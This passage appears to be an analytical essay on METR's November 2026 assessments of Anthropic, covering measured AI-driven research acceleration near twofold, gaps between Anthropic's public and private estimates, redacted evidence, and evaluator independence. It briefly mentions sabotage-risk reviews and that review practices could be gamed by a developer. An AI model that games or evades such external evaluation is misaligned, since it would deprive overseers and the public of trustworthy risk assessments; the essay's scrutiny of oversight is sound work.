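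METR published two further assessments on 5 November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in public, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy looked as if it had been crossed (quoted in Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, so one of the least lenient assessors also had some of the closest ties to the largest EA funder.

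In the other assessment, METR tried to measure the acceleration itself. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. This is about twice the earlier speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the change.

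According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the result went against these forecasts, it is less likely to be wishful thinking. But it is weaker evidence of METR's independence from Anthropic than the March and May findings, because investors might be pleased to hear, just before a share sale, that the company was moving twice as fast.

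METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was technically accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

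### The redactions

Readers of the November assessment can't check most of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

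Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its business.

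METR's right to announce the redactions is valuable because without it, the public would have seen a short report with no sign that anything was missing. Anthropic had already given METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which lets a reviewer judge whether the cuts matter. METR has warned that its review practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

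METR's ties matter more because of the redactions. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, so its makers' connections matter little. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that, METR says, often had several plausible interpretations. An unconnected evaluator could check that judgement if Anthropic showed it the same material. In October Anthropic was working with SecureBio and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, but it had given none of them as much access as it gave METR.
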